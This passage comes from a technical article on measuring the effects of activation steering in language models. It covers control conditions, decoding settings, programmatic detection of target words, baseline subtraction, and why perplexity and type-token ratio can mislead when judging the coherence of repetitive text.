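| Embedding difference | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The embedding vector also did far more damage. On unrelated prefixes it raised perplexity by 1.42, against 0.08 for the Hangman vector.

A vector built against one source word generalizes poorly to others. When the unsteered model would have written "lender" or "branch", the treasury vector shifted the output to some other word close to "bank" instead of to "treasury". Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the same-concept score to 1.46 and the related-concept score to 0.79. On source words that were not used to build the vector, it scored 0.59. A test that uses only the source word behind the vector will therefore overstate how well the vector generalizes.

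### What the AutoLexSteer scores measure

The 60% filter makes the highest score hard to interpret. In a same-concept prefix, the intended word is the target itself, so the model had already written "bank" without steering in at least three of five samples. If the unsteered rate is exactly 60% and the judge gives points only for improvement over the unsteered text, as instructed, at most 40% of outputs can receive the full 2 points, and the average can't exceed 0.8. The reported average is 1.28. If the judge instead gives 2 points for any fluent use of the target, the model would score about 1.2 at that same rate without steering, and the vector would have added almost nothing.

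This argument is not conclusive, because five samples are few and a prefix with a true rate of 40% would still pass the filter about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also don't specify which model produced the samples, and a different model could have a lower rate. Scores for unsteered text would settle the matter, but they don't report any for words. They do for refusal and honesty, where unsteered outputs scored 0.46 for refusal and 0.39 for honesty, and steered outputs scored 1.66 and 1.54.

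The related-concept score of 0.66 is better evidence, because the unsteered model usually writes the source word there and has little chance to write the target. Concrete targets also have a smaller advantage on related-concept prefixes. On same-concept prefixes, the five concrete targets (bank, teacher, airport, clinic and machine) average 1.45 and the other ten average 1.19. On related-concept prefixes, the averages are 0.73 and 0.63, and the highest-scoring word is "negligence", at 0.94.

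Wang and colleagues count the low score of 0.18 on unrelated prefixes as a success because they want a vector that leaves other sentences alone. For an experimenter who wants to introduce a new word into a text, that score is close to a failure. But these prefixes leave little chance of a higher one. When a sentence about a vaccine appointment stops at "the local", the model can't first write a context in which "bank" would fit. A test of adaptation needs to combine AutoLexSteer's controls with prompts that end earlier.

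### Comparison conditions

Every steered text needs something to stand against, and each comparison removes a different explanation of the result.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Several baseline continuations | The word or the new wording would have appeared anyway |
| Random vectors of equal length | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| The vector for another word | Steering toward any word has the same effect |
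| Plain prompting | The prompt or the model has no room for a good sentence |

One baseline continuation per prompt is enough under greedy decoding, but sampling requires more than one because unsteered continuations of the same prompt also differ. Hanna and Ameisen measured how many tokens a steered couplet shared with the original before they diverged, and compared this with the number shared after resampling without steering. Steering changed the line no more than resampling did in the two smallest models, but it changed the line more in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Without that comparison, random variation in the small models could have been mistaken for an effect of the steering vector.

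A random vector should have the same length as the steering vector and be added at the same layer and positions, which is how *Steering Awareness* scales its random control. A single random vector can give an unusual result by chance, so Wu and colleagues use five. Random vectors are still a fairly weak control, because a real steering vector points along a direction the model uses to represent information, while a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any given direction of that kind. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in magnitude.

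The vector for another word is a stricter control because it is a real steering vector too. Wu and colleagues pair each target $T$ with a control $C$ and measure

$$\Delta(v) = \big[\log p_v(T) - \log p_v(C)\big] - \big[\log p_0(T) - \log p_0(C)\big]$$

where $p_v$ is the probability under steering with $v$ and $p_0$ is the probability without steering. The target's vector must make $\Delta$ positive, the control's vector must make it negative, and random vectors must do neither. When Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on other concepts, 71% to 100% of concepts passed, depending on the size of the Qwen3 model. With one hand-picked setting for all sizes, the pass rate fell as low as 25%.

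An experimenter can also apply this test to generated text by steering the same prompts toward "umbrella" and then toward "lantern", and counting both words in both sets of outputs. If the lantern texts mention rain as often as the umbrella texts do, the rain in the umbrella texts is not an adaptation to the target word.

The measure used to choose the layer matters. Wu and colleagues scored log-probabilities, and every Qwen3 model they tuned in detail did best when steered about 80% of the way through its layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which also measures probabilities, found that steering Gemma-2-2B toward factual concepts had no effect at layer 15 but worked at layer 22. Wang and colleagues scored written continuations and chose a layer about a third of the way through Llama. The models and methods differ, so the contrast proves little, but we would expect it if probability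 scores favor the direct route. Experimenters studying adaptation should tune steering by scoring generated text.

A prompted condition shows what the model can do when asked directly. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared three steering methods with prompts such as "You are a chatbot that specializes in" followed by the concept. Across 60 concepts, prompting introduced the concept more effectively than steering. The gap depends on the target, though. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Neither comparison covers adaptation to a single word, so the experimenter has to run the prompted condition with the target words themselves.

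### Decoding settings, samples and model type

All conditions should use the same decoding settings, and a report should state them in full. Macocco and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.6, which restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 60%. A low top-p can hide a partial effect, since a target word whose probability rises from 0.1% to 5% may still fall outside the set.

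They also set the repetition penalty to 1.0, which switches it off. A common version of this penalty divides the positive logits of tokens that have already occurred by a fixed number. At a penalty of 1.3, a logit of 12 falls to about 9.2, which can be enough to stop the model from repeating "umbrella" over and over. The text then looks better, although the steering is just as excessive. Some implementations also penalise tokens from the prompt. The instruction in the prompted condition contains the target word, so the penalty would suppress the word there but not in the steered condition.

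Greedy decoding makes comparisons easy, but it produces only one continuation per prompt. Pres and colleagues steered a model toward preferring immediate rewards, then asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The printed answer was to wait, which suggests that steering failed, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at the deciding token, so sampling again could have produced the opposite answer.

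For a fixed number of texts, it is usually better to have more prompts than more samples per prompt. If success rates vary between prompts with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and between samples of one prompt with variance $\sigma_w^2$, the average over $P$ prompts with $S$ samples each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{PS}$$

Drawing more samples per prompt shrinks only the second term. With invented variances of 0.04 between prompts and 0.20 within prompts, 20 prompts with 50 samples each give a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, and 100 prompts with 10 samples each give 2.4. Macocco and colleagues used a design close to the second, with 1,000 continuations per concept from 100 prompts such as "Tell a story".

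A target word is more likely to appear in a longer text. If it has a 0.5% chance at every token, it appears at least once in about 10% of 20-token texts and 39% of 100-token texts, so success rates from texts of different lengths are not comparable. A short limit can also cut off a text before the model starts repeating itself. Macocco and colleagues generated up to 100 tokens, then checked 300-token texts and found that the relative changes in their measures were negligible. That check is worth repeating for single words, which they didn't study separately from topics.

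Base models have learned only to continue text, so story fragments suit them as prompts. An instruction-tuned model may treat the same fragment as a message and reply to it, so its prompt needs to use the chat format it was trained on and explicitly ask it to continue the story. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models chose "a" or "an" slightly more accurately, while instruction-tuned models did much better at choosing "is" or "are" after a small subtraction. Macocco and colleagues found steering far less effective on instruction-tuned models, so a strength tuned on a base model may not work on its instruction-tuned version. Each type also needs its own unsteered baseline.

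## Checking by program whether the target word appears

A few lines of code can check thousands of outputs for the target word in seconds, applying the same rule to steered and unsteered text. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the word.

### The procedure

The experimenter first writes down the accepted forms of the target, before looking at any steered output. For "umbrella", the check could look like this:

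```
accepted = {"umbrella", "umbrellas", "umbrella's"}

check(prompt_tokens, all_tokens):
    new_text = decode(all_tokens after the first length(prompt_tokens))
    text     = casefold(unicode_NFKC(new_text))
    text     = replace curly apostrophes in text with straight ones
    words    = runs of letters in text, allowing an apostrophe inside
    hits     = positions in words, from 1, that hold an accepted form
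    present  = hits is not empty
    first    = the first of hits, or none
    count    = length(hits)
    share    = count / length(words), or 0 if there are no words
    return present, first, count, share
```

Many generation libraries return the prompt and the continuation as one sequence, so the function removes the prompt before checking for the target word. Otherwise every output in the prompted condition would pass, because the instruction in its prompt contains the target word. Removing the prompt by token count is safer than searching for its text, since decoding can change the spacing.

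NFKC is a standard Unicode form that merges different encodings of the same letter, such as "é" as one character and "é" as "e" plus an accent. It doesn't change curly apostrophes, so a separate line handles them. Case-folding makes "Umbrella" match "umbrella", and splitting the text into whole words stops "bankrupt" from counting as "bank".

The function can still count part of a word as the target word. If the prompt ends in "river" and the model adds "bank" without a space, the full text reads "riverbank", but the function checks only "bank". When the prompt ends in a letter and the continuation starts with one, the function should skip the continuation's first run of letters.

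Here is what the function returns for some of the invented continuations of "Before she left the house, Nora picked up":

| Continuation | First | Count | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | 1 | 1 | 100% | bare word |
| "an umbrella and an umbrella and an umbrella and an" | 2 | 3 | 30% | runaway repetition |
| "an umbrella. Umbrellas are made of nylon or polyester, and a good umbrella has eight ribs." | 2 | 3 | 19% | present |
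| "a slice of umbrella and ate it on the way to the bus." | 4 | 1 | 8% | present |
| "an umbrella, because the sky over the harbour had gone dark." | 2 | 1 | 9% | present |

The program labels an output a bare word if it contains the target and fewer than three other words, and runaway repetition if the target occurs at least three times and makes up at least 25% of the words. These thresholds are arbitrary, and the text about nylon comes close to being labeled runaway repetition, so they need tuning on outputs that the final test doesn't use.

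The last two rows have nearly identical numbers, so no threshold on position, count or share will separate the absurd sentence from the good one.

The second rule also misses loops that don't contain the target. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) use a more general test, which flags a response if more than 30% of its three-word sequences repeat. They steered Qwen3-8B along contrasts such as honesty versus deception. At their highest strength and best layer, the test flagged 16.6% of responses when they added the vector and 47.0% when they subtracted it. A strength that causes little repetition when adding a word's vector may therefore cause much more when subtracting it.

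### Where the check goes wrong

The next table compares a plain substring search with the whole-word check. The target is the financial noun "bank" unless the table names another, and the accepted forms include the plural. Wang and colleagues obtained the text about the flood with their embedding vector. The other texts are invented.

| Text | Substring search | Whole-word check | Intended use? |
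|---|---|---|---|
| "the firm went bankrupt in spring" | found | not found | no |
| "showed clinical signs" (target "clinic") | found | not found | no |
| "two banks turned him down" | found | found | yes |
| "fell asleep on the riverbank" | found | not found | no |
| "gave blood at the blood bank" | found | found | no |
| "Mr Banks locked the door" | found | found | no |
| "the word 'bank' has four letters" | found | found | no |
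| "bank of the river, away from the rising flood" | found | found | no |
| "took her savings to the ba" (cut off) | not found | not found | probably |

Matching only at word boundaries fixes the errors in the first two rows and the one with "riverbank". Plurals are matched only if the list of accepted forms includes them. A stemmer strips endings so that related forms match, but the widely used Porter stemmer reduces "clinical" to "clinic", so it again counts "clinical" as a use of "clinic". A lemmatiser, which looks up dictionary forms, keeps the two words separate. However, it often needs to know the part of speech, and part-of-speech taggers are less reliable on text that steering has damaged. For a single target word, a handwritten list takes a minute to write and anyone can inspect it.

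Which forms of the target word to accept depends on the claim. If the vector is meant to produce the noun "blame", then "blamed" is a near miss and should be counted in a separate column. Near misses are common because steering vectors seldom promote only one form of a word. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, compared some of their word vectors with the stored vectors of the vocabulary. The top match for the "Europe" vector was "European". For "water vapor", the top matches were forms of "water" and the Spanish "agua", and none related to vapor. A check for a two-word target therefore has to require both words in sequence. If the model switches language, a count of translations is a useful diagnostic.

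A check on decoded text works even when the target word spans several tokens. A search for token IDs would have to cover every way of splitting the word into tokens, with and without a leading space or a capital letter.

The length limit can cut a word short, as in the last row. If generation stopped at the limit and the final letters could begin an accepted form, the experimenter can generate a few more tokens and check again. This also corrects false matches where the output ends in "bank" only because the limit cut off a longer word.

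Names, and words that are mentioned rather than used, are harder to detect. Keeping the original capitals helps with names, since "Banks" in the middle of a sentence is probably a surname. Quotation marks are a poor guide to mentions, because a character in a story can say "Take an umbrella" and use the word normally. A list of word forms can't separate the senses of "bank", such as a blood bank and a riverbank. A program could look for "river" or "flood" near the target, but a list of such clues would never be complete, so it is better to leave the question of sense to a reader.

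### Precision and recall

A person has to read some outputs to find out how often the check is wrong. For example, someone could read 200 steered texts and mark whether each uses "bank" in the financial sense. Comparing these marks with the program's results gives the program's precision, which is the share of the texts it flags that are correct, and its recall, which is the share of real cases that it finds.

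| | Reader: financial sense | Reader: no financial sense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program finds "bank" | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Program finds nothing | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Precision is 84% (84/100) and recall is 93% (84/90). The program detects the word in 50% of the texts, while the reader finds the intended use in 45%. A substring search on the same texts might find 88 of the 90 real cases along with 42 false ones, for a recall of 98% but a precision of 68%.

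These figures depend on what the reader is asked. For example, the 16 false finds might be ten riverbanks, four surnames and two mentions, and the six misses might be compounds such as "megabank" and words with a stray space inside. If the question is only whether the word occurs, the riverbanks and mentions are correct finds, so precision rises to 96% and recall to 96/102, or 94%. The check measures presence well and intended use less well, so a report should specify which of the two its precision refers to.

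Precision also falls when the word is rare. If only 10 of the 200 texts used the financial sense and the program made errors at the same rates, it would find about 9 of them along with 28 false cases, and precision would be about 25%. The error rates would change too, because steering produces some of the mentions of riverbanks. The reader therefore needs a sample from every condition and steering strength. Each sample has to include texts in which the program found nothing, because misses can only occur in those texts.

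### Subtracting the baseline rate

The share of steered texts with the target word includes some that would have contained it anyway. In this invented example, 100 prompts each get one steered and one unsteered continuation under greedy decoding:

| | Unsteered text has the word | Unsteered text lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Steered text has the word | 4 | 42 |
| Steered text lacks it | 2 | 52 |

The word appears in 46% of the steered texts and 6% of the unsteered ones, so steering raised the rate by 40 percentage points. Only the prompts where the two texts disagree affect this difference. With $b = 42$ gains, $c = 2$ losses and $n = 100$ prompts,

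$$\hat{d} = \frac{b - c}{n} = 0.40, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{44 - 16}}{100} \approx 0.053$$

A 95% confidence interval is about $0.40 \pm 1.96 \times 0.053$, or 30 to 50 percentage points. This approximation is poor when there are few disagreements, but McNemar's exact test, which Stolfo and colleagues use, still works. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 2 if gains and losses were equally likely, which is less than one in a billion.

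With several samples per prompt, the experimenter can subtract the unsteered rate from the steered rate for each prompt and average these differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. Treating 1,000 texts from 100 prompts as 1,000 independent trials would usually make the confidence interval too narrow.

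A report should give the rates with and without steering as well as the difference, because a word that is already common has little room to increase. Subtracting the rates removes the check's errors only if they are equally common in both conditions. False matches on surnames will mostly cancel, but a vector that makes the model write about riverbanks adds false matches only to the steered outputs.

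### How studies have counted words

Turner and colleagues did an early version of this count in 2023. They gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", steered it with a vector for weddings, generated 200 completions of 40 tokens for each layer, and counted wedding-related words. At the best layer, over 90% of completions contained at least one, compared with about 2% without steering.

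That gap is far too large to be noise, but every completion followed the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the rate varies between prompts. The count also covered a topic rather than a single target word. Turner and colleagues list nine words for sorting web documents, including "wedding", "marry", "groom" and "honeymoon", and they apparently used the same list for the completions. A model that wrote "bride" in every completion but never "wedding" would score 100%. Some of the words are also ambiguous, since "groom" can mean to brush an animal and "Wed" is short for Wednesday.

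Turner and colleagues also give an example where counting the target word is misleading. With a coefficient of 100 and a vector from a pair of sentences about weddings, the model produced fragments such as "This is the wedding that I'm not even thinking about anymore." The completion contains "wedding" twice and would pass any presence check, but they list it among their notably ineffective examples.

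Stolfo and colleagues worked with single words, which is closer to the present task. For each keyword they took 20 requests, such as a request for facts about a footballer, and recorded the activations with and without an added instruction to include the word. They used the average difference as the steering vector. They then tested Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B on 86 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and used the benchmark's script to look for the keyword. Anyone who reuses such a script should first check how it matches words, because a substring rule would accept "bankrupt" for "bank".

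Steering made both models include the target word more often, with and without the written instruction. The evidence for this increase is weaker than Stolfo and colleagues suggest by calling it notable. They mark improvements with $p < 0.01$ with an asterisk, and their chart for word inclusion has none, while their chart for word exclusion has three. Adding the word to eight of the 86 responses and removing it from none would have been enough for an asterisk. Steering may have added the word to fewer responses than that, or removed it from enough others to offset many of the gains, or the asterisks may be missing for some other reason.

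The keyword answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long, compared with 40 for the wedding completions, and this difference alone makes the two sets of rates incomparable. Stolfo and colleagues also tuned the layer and strength on words that GPT-4o had listed as likely to appear in the answer. An unsteered model would often write such words too, so without an unsteered baseline, a high inclusion rate on that set is weak evidence of the vector's effect.

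They also report that choosing settings by pass/fail checks sometimes led to over-steering. IFEval's test for sections, for example, checks that the sections are present, but not that they contain anything. In one of their examples, a model steered toward capital letters wrote its list in capitals as asked, but the list repeated the same two sentences about a character's redemption. A check for the target word has the same weakness, since repetitive text can pass if it contains the word.

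Scherbakov and colleagues measured the share of words instead of the share of texts. For each of 20 of their contrasts, they chose the 20 words that most often distinguished stories about the concept from stories about its opposite, excluding 68 very common words. They then counted these words in Qwen3-8B's responses to eight prompts per contrast at each layer from 18 to 24. The strength is a fraction of the typical length of the residual-stream vector. The steering score is a judge's rating from 0 to 2 that combines the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency.

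| Strength | Share of listed words | Rise over baseline (points) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87% | | |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 0.39 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 2.12 | 1.35 |

Between strengths 0.25 and 0.5, the rise in word share over the baseline more than doubled, while the steering score hardly changed. Across the 20 contrasts, this rise had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the steering score. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that using more of the concept's words doesn't by itself make a response better, and the flat score at the top of the strength range supports this.

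The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only 20 contrasts. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The targets were also behaviours, such as setting boundaries, that a model can express without any of the listed words. By contrast, a model can't use "umbrella" in a sentence without writing it, so when the target is a single word, its appearance is necessary but not sufficient for coherent use.

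A share of all words is also sensitive to a few bad texts. If one response in fifty consisted entirely of a listed word, it would add about two percentage points to the share, as much as the measured rise at strength 0.5. A few such responses can't fully explain the rise here, because the share rose for all 20 contrasts. Scherbakov and colleagues did see this kind of distortion in another test, where they steered more strongly and in seven languages. At the two higher strengths, only one contrast, "uses first-person", received any credit for expressing the concept, and its outputs had collapsed into a repeated "I". The share of texts that contain the word at least once is less affected, because each repetitive text counts only once.

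### Reading the next-token probability instead

An experimenter can also read the target word's probability directly from the model, with and without steering, instead of generating text. This takes little compute and is far more sensitive. If steering raises the probability of "umbrella" at some position from 0.01% to 0.1%, one run of the model per condition is enough to detect the change, while the word would probably not appear at that position in any of fifty sampled texts.

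Turner and colleagues took this measurement on 500 web documents. At each position, they recorded the log-probability of the actual next token with and without the wedding vector, then averaged the change for each token. The log-probability of "bride" rose by 1.62 on average, making it about five times as likely, and that of "wedding" rose by 1.03, making it nearly three times as likely. The tokens with the largest gains were mostly related to weddings, but also included "OG" and "08". An experimenter who checked only the target word would miss these side effects.

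This measurement covers only the places where a human writer had used the word. "Bride" became more likely in sentences that called for a bride, which leaves open whether the model would also insert it into sentences that don't. Nor does a fivefold gain in probability mean a fivefold gain in presence. If $p_t$ is the probability of the target at step $t$, given that it hasn't appeared yet, the chance that it appears within $T$ tokens is

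$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - p_t)$$

If $p_t$ is constant throughout a 40-token text, raising it from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the chance that the target word appears at least once from 4% to 18%. Under greedy decoding, the same increase might not change the text at all.

When a word spans several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. GPT-2 splits "Weddings" into three tokens, so its probability is $p(\text{W}) \times p(\text{edd} \mid \text{W}) \times p(\text{ings} \mid \text{W, edd})$. The first token's probability alone is misleading because many words share that token. In measurements by Turner and colleagues, the probability of the fragment "br" rose more than that of "wedding", probably because "br" begins words such as "bridesmaid", but it also begins words unrelated to weddings. Each accepted form, capitalized or not, has its own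 probability, and the experimenter has to add these up.

The main drawback of measuring the target word's probability at a single position is that it favours vectors that push the word out directly over those that lead the text towards it. Suppose a vector makes the model continue "Before she left the house, Nora" with "saw the rain and went back for her umbrella". The most likely next word after the prompt is a verb, so the probability of "umbrella" there may be close to zero with or without steering. The vector would then seem to have failed, although it produced the kind of adapted sentence the experimenter wanted. A vector that pushes "umbrella" into the verb's place would score much higher despite producing much worse text.

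Probability readings are most useful for narrowing down layers and strengths, and for checking whether a vector that never produces its target word still makes that word more likely. The presence rate should be measured on generated text. Softer scores, such as embedding similarity or a judge's rating of how present the concept is, give partial credit when the target is "umbrella" and the model writes "raincoat". They help diagnose near misses but don't show whether the target word appeared.

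## Measuring coherence without being misled by repetition

After a program finds the target word, experimenters still have to judge whether the text makes sense. Reading thousands of outputs is slow, so they often use a metric that a program can compute. The most popular one, perplexity, is low for predictable text, so it can be low for text that just repeats the same phrase. Experimenters need to check any such metric against a written definition of coherence.

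### What counts as a break

Two raters will probably agree more often if they look for specific faults than if they rate their overall impression. For example, they can read the prompt and output together and mark the first word where the text becomes incoherent. The examples below are invented.

| Break | Not a break |
|---|---|
| Words that form no sentence: "picked up the of umbrella and" | A fragment that people do use: "An umbrella. Typical." |
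| A phrase that keeps returning and adds nothing | A stutter, a refrain or a list |
| Something that makes no sense in the story: "ate a slice of umbrella" | An odd event that the story allows, such as a flying umbrella in a fairy tale |
| A text that has lost the prompt, so that Nora is gone | A new scene that follows from the old one |

Repetition needs the most careful wording in the judge's instructions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives its judge worked examples of natural hesitation ("I I I just couldn't remember what to buy") and of a degenerate loop (a Cinderella story that keeps returning to her cruel father).

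Studies disagree on whether coherence includes relevance to the prompt. Macocco and colleagues told their judge to rate fluency alone and scored relevance separately. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, describe coherence as fluency, structure and grammar, but their judge also considers relevance and scores off-topic answers below 25 out of 100. A well-written but off-topic answer could therefore get top marks for fluency in the first study and a low coherence score in the second.

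Coherence here requires both fluency and a sensible continuation of the prompt. It is best to score the two separately, because a single low score doesn't show whether the grammar is broken or the topic is lost. The second score has to measure whether the continuation makes sense, not just whether it stays on topic. Macocco and colleagues checked whether the text was related to the instruction in topic, regardless of coherence. "A slice of umbrella and ate it on the way to the bus" is grammatical and still about Nora's morning, so it could pass both of their checks.

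### Which part of the output to judge

The verdict also depends on how much of the output the rater reads. Suppose a steered model continues "Before she left the house, Nora picked up" with "an umbrella, because the sky had gone dark. She took the umbrella because the umbrella was an umbrella and the umbrella was an umbrella and the".

| Span | Words judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the target word | 2 | coherent |
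| The sentence that holds the target word | 8 | coherent |
| The whole output | 26 | not coherent |

Hanna and Ameisen asked their judge about coherence only up to the target word. That suits a study of planning, which is about how the model leads up to a word, but it ignores any collapse that the word sets off. The test is also much easier to pass when the target is the second word than when it is the fortieth, because there is less text before it that could be incoherent. The baseline continuation usually has no target word, so the experimenter has to cut it to the same number of words as the steered one for a fair comparison.

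A longer span of text is more likely to contain a break in coherence, just as it is more likely to contain the target word, so coherence rates from spans of different lengths are not comparable.

For most purposes, the main score should cover the whole output up to a fixed number of words, since that is what a user would read. If raters also record where the text first breaks, they don't have to judge the shorter spans separately. In the example, the first break comes at about word 13, so the text passes on both shorter spans.

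### Texts cut off by the token limit

Most experiments stop generation after a fixed number of tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. Steering doesn't cause this cutoff, so it shouldn't lower the coherence score.

Penalising unfinished sentences can also bias the comparison, because steering can change how long the texts are. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B toward compassion with a fixed vector, responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many of the long responses were probably cut off. A judge applying this penalty would have marked down the steered responses more often than the baseline ones, whatever their quality.

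In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tell the judge in their rubric that responses have a fixed token budget and may stop mid-sentence, and that this is not a fluency defect. Fully fluent text scores 2 even if it stops abruptly, and text with minor faults scores 1. Text scores 0 if it is incoherent, severely ungrammatical or stuck in a loop, or if it ends in the middle of a word.

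Cowley and colleagues' rule that a half-finished word is a real generation failure is questionable, because a token limit can also cut a word short, for example "Weddings" to "Wedd". Long or rare target words are especially likely to be cut off this way.

It is safer to record why each generation stopped. If it reached the length limit, the program can remove an unfinished last word before the judge sees the text. If the model stopped mid-word on its own, that is a real fault. Trimming back to the last complete sentence would remove too much, because it would delete any repetitive loop that has no full stop.

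### Perplexity and type-token ratio

To compute perplexity, a scoring model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the output token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the output tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of output tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities is 1/20. Some experimenters leave out $x$ and score the output alone, but then the score doesn't measure whether the output is still relevant to the prompt.

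Perplexity is low for any text that the scoring model can predict well, which includes loops as well as plain, correct prose. Suppose a six-token phrase has a probability of 0.05 per token the first time it occurs, for a perplexity of 20. If the model then repeats the phrase nine times, with a probability of 0.95 for each repeated token, the perplexity of all 60 tokens is only 1.4, and a longer loop would score even better.

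The type-token ratio is the number of different words $V$ divided by the total number of words $N$:

$$\mathrm{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}$$

One steered output in Macocco and colleagues' paper begins "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and then repeats itself. The sentence has 10 words, six of them different, so its ratio of different words to total words is 0.60. Written twice, it has 20 words but still only six different ones, and the ratio falls to 0.30. A high ratio indicates varied vocabulary. The ratio doesn't depend on word order, so a shuffled sentence scores the same as the original.

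### Comparing the measures with judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues ran the largest direct test of these measures on steered text. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B and of Qwen3 at three sizes (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters). Their 60 concepts were ten categories, such as vegetables and clothes, and five members of each category.

They compared five ways of bringing a concept into the text. One was a prompt, and another was fine-tuning a small set of added weights on 400 sentences about the concept. The other three were steering methods that contrasted the same 400 sentences with sentences about other concepts. These were Contrastive Activation Addition; Inference-Time Intervention, which takes its direction from a classifier that separates the two sets of sentences; and Linear AcT, which fits a linear map that moves activations from one set toward the other.

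For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of generic prompts. OLMo2-32B, an open model that wasn't part of the comparison, rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for fluency, for presence of the concept and for relation to the prompt. They also checked a sample of its ratings against their own.

In the base models, steering that introduced the concept also reduced fluency and adherence to the prompt, partly because the texts were repetitive. Contrastive Activation Addition had the best trade-off of the three steering methods. Macocco and colleagues then averaged the scores for each combination of model and method and computed rank correlations between the averages. The correlation with judged fluency was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio.

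They also tested embedding similarity, the cosine between the vectors that a separate model, Sentence-BERT, produces for the concept's name and the continuation. It had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's rating of concept presence. But the judge rated presence "without regard for grammar or logical coherence", so a repetitive loop could score high on both measures.

Five of the printed texts show how the measures behave. The last column comes from counting the words in each text, ignoring capitals.

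| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement about London's financial district and population | 14.41 | −0.001 | 1.00 |
| A story opening about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.224 | 0.90 |
| Plain facts about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.542 | 0.58 |
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", and so on | 4.29 | 0.600 | 0.17 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 | 0.86 |

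The loop has the best perplexity of the five texts, and the well-formed question has the worst. Macocco and colleagues attribute the question's score to its unusual use of "carrot" and its short length, since early tokens are hard to predict from so little context. The loop is also more similar to "carrot" than the sensible text about carrots is, and only the type-token ratio distinguishes it from the other texts.

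### Why the correlations do not carry over to single outputs

The correlation of 0.81 comes from 48 averages, which matches eight models under six conditions if unconditioned text is one of them. It shows that methods with a higher average type-token ratio tend to produce more fluent text on average, but not that the ratio can tell good individual outputs from bad ones.

Embedding similarity is a less reliable guide to single texts than the 0.97 correlation between averages suggests. Texts that the judge rated 1 for concept presence had a mean similarity of 0.202 (standard deviation 0.133), while texts rated 2 had a mean of 0.391 (standard deviation 0.153). If both distributions are roughly normal, a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about a quarter of each group. The type-token ratio has a weaker correlation, so it is unlikely to do better on single texts.

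The invented continuations about Nora show how repetition can make coherence measurements misleading. The repetition column gives the share of three-word sequences that occurred earlier in the text.

| Continuation | Type-token ratio | Three-word repetition | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | 1.00 | none to count | no |
| "an umbrella. Umbrellas are made of nylon or polyester, and a good umbrella has eight ribs." | 0.94 | 0% | no |
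| "a slice of umbrella and ate it on the way to the bus." | 0.92 | 0% | no |
| "an umbrella, because the sky over the harbour had gone dark." | 0.91 | 0% | yes |
| "an umbrella and an umbrella and an umbrella and an" | 0.30 | 63% | no |

The only good continuation ranks fourth of five. A bare word gets a perfect ratio because a text of one word can't repeat anything.

The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" and "of" recur. For illustration, if the number of different words grows as the 0.8 power of the text's length, which is plausible, a ratio of 0.90 at 20 words becomes 0.65 at 100 words with no change in quality. The usual remedy is to compute the ratio in a sliding window of fixed size, for example 20 words, and average the results. Texts shorter than the window need separate treatment.

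Two features of the experiment may also have raised the correlation. First, the fluency rubric names repetition as a reason for a score of 0, so the judge was partly rating the same thing that the type-token ratio measures. Second, Macocco and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned models wrote shorter texts with a more varied vocabulary and were almost always fluent. The difference between these models and the others could therefore produce much of the correlation, even if the ratio predicted fluency poorly within each group.

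Perplexity may still carry some information about quality despite its correlation of 0. A rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall, but both very low perplexity (repetitive loops) and very high perplexity (nonsense) can indicate bad text. The instruction-tuned models also had higher perplexity and high fluency, which could cancel an opposite trend among the base models. The result does rule out treating low perplexity as a sign of good quality.

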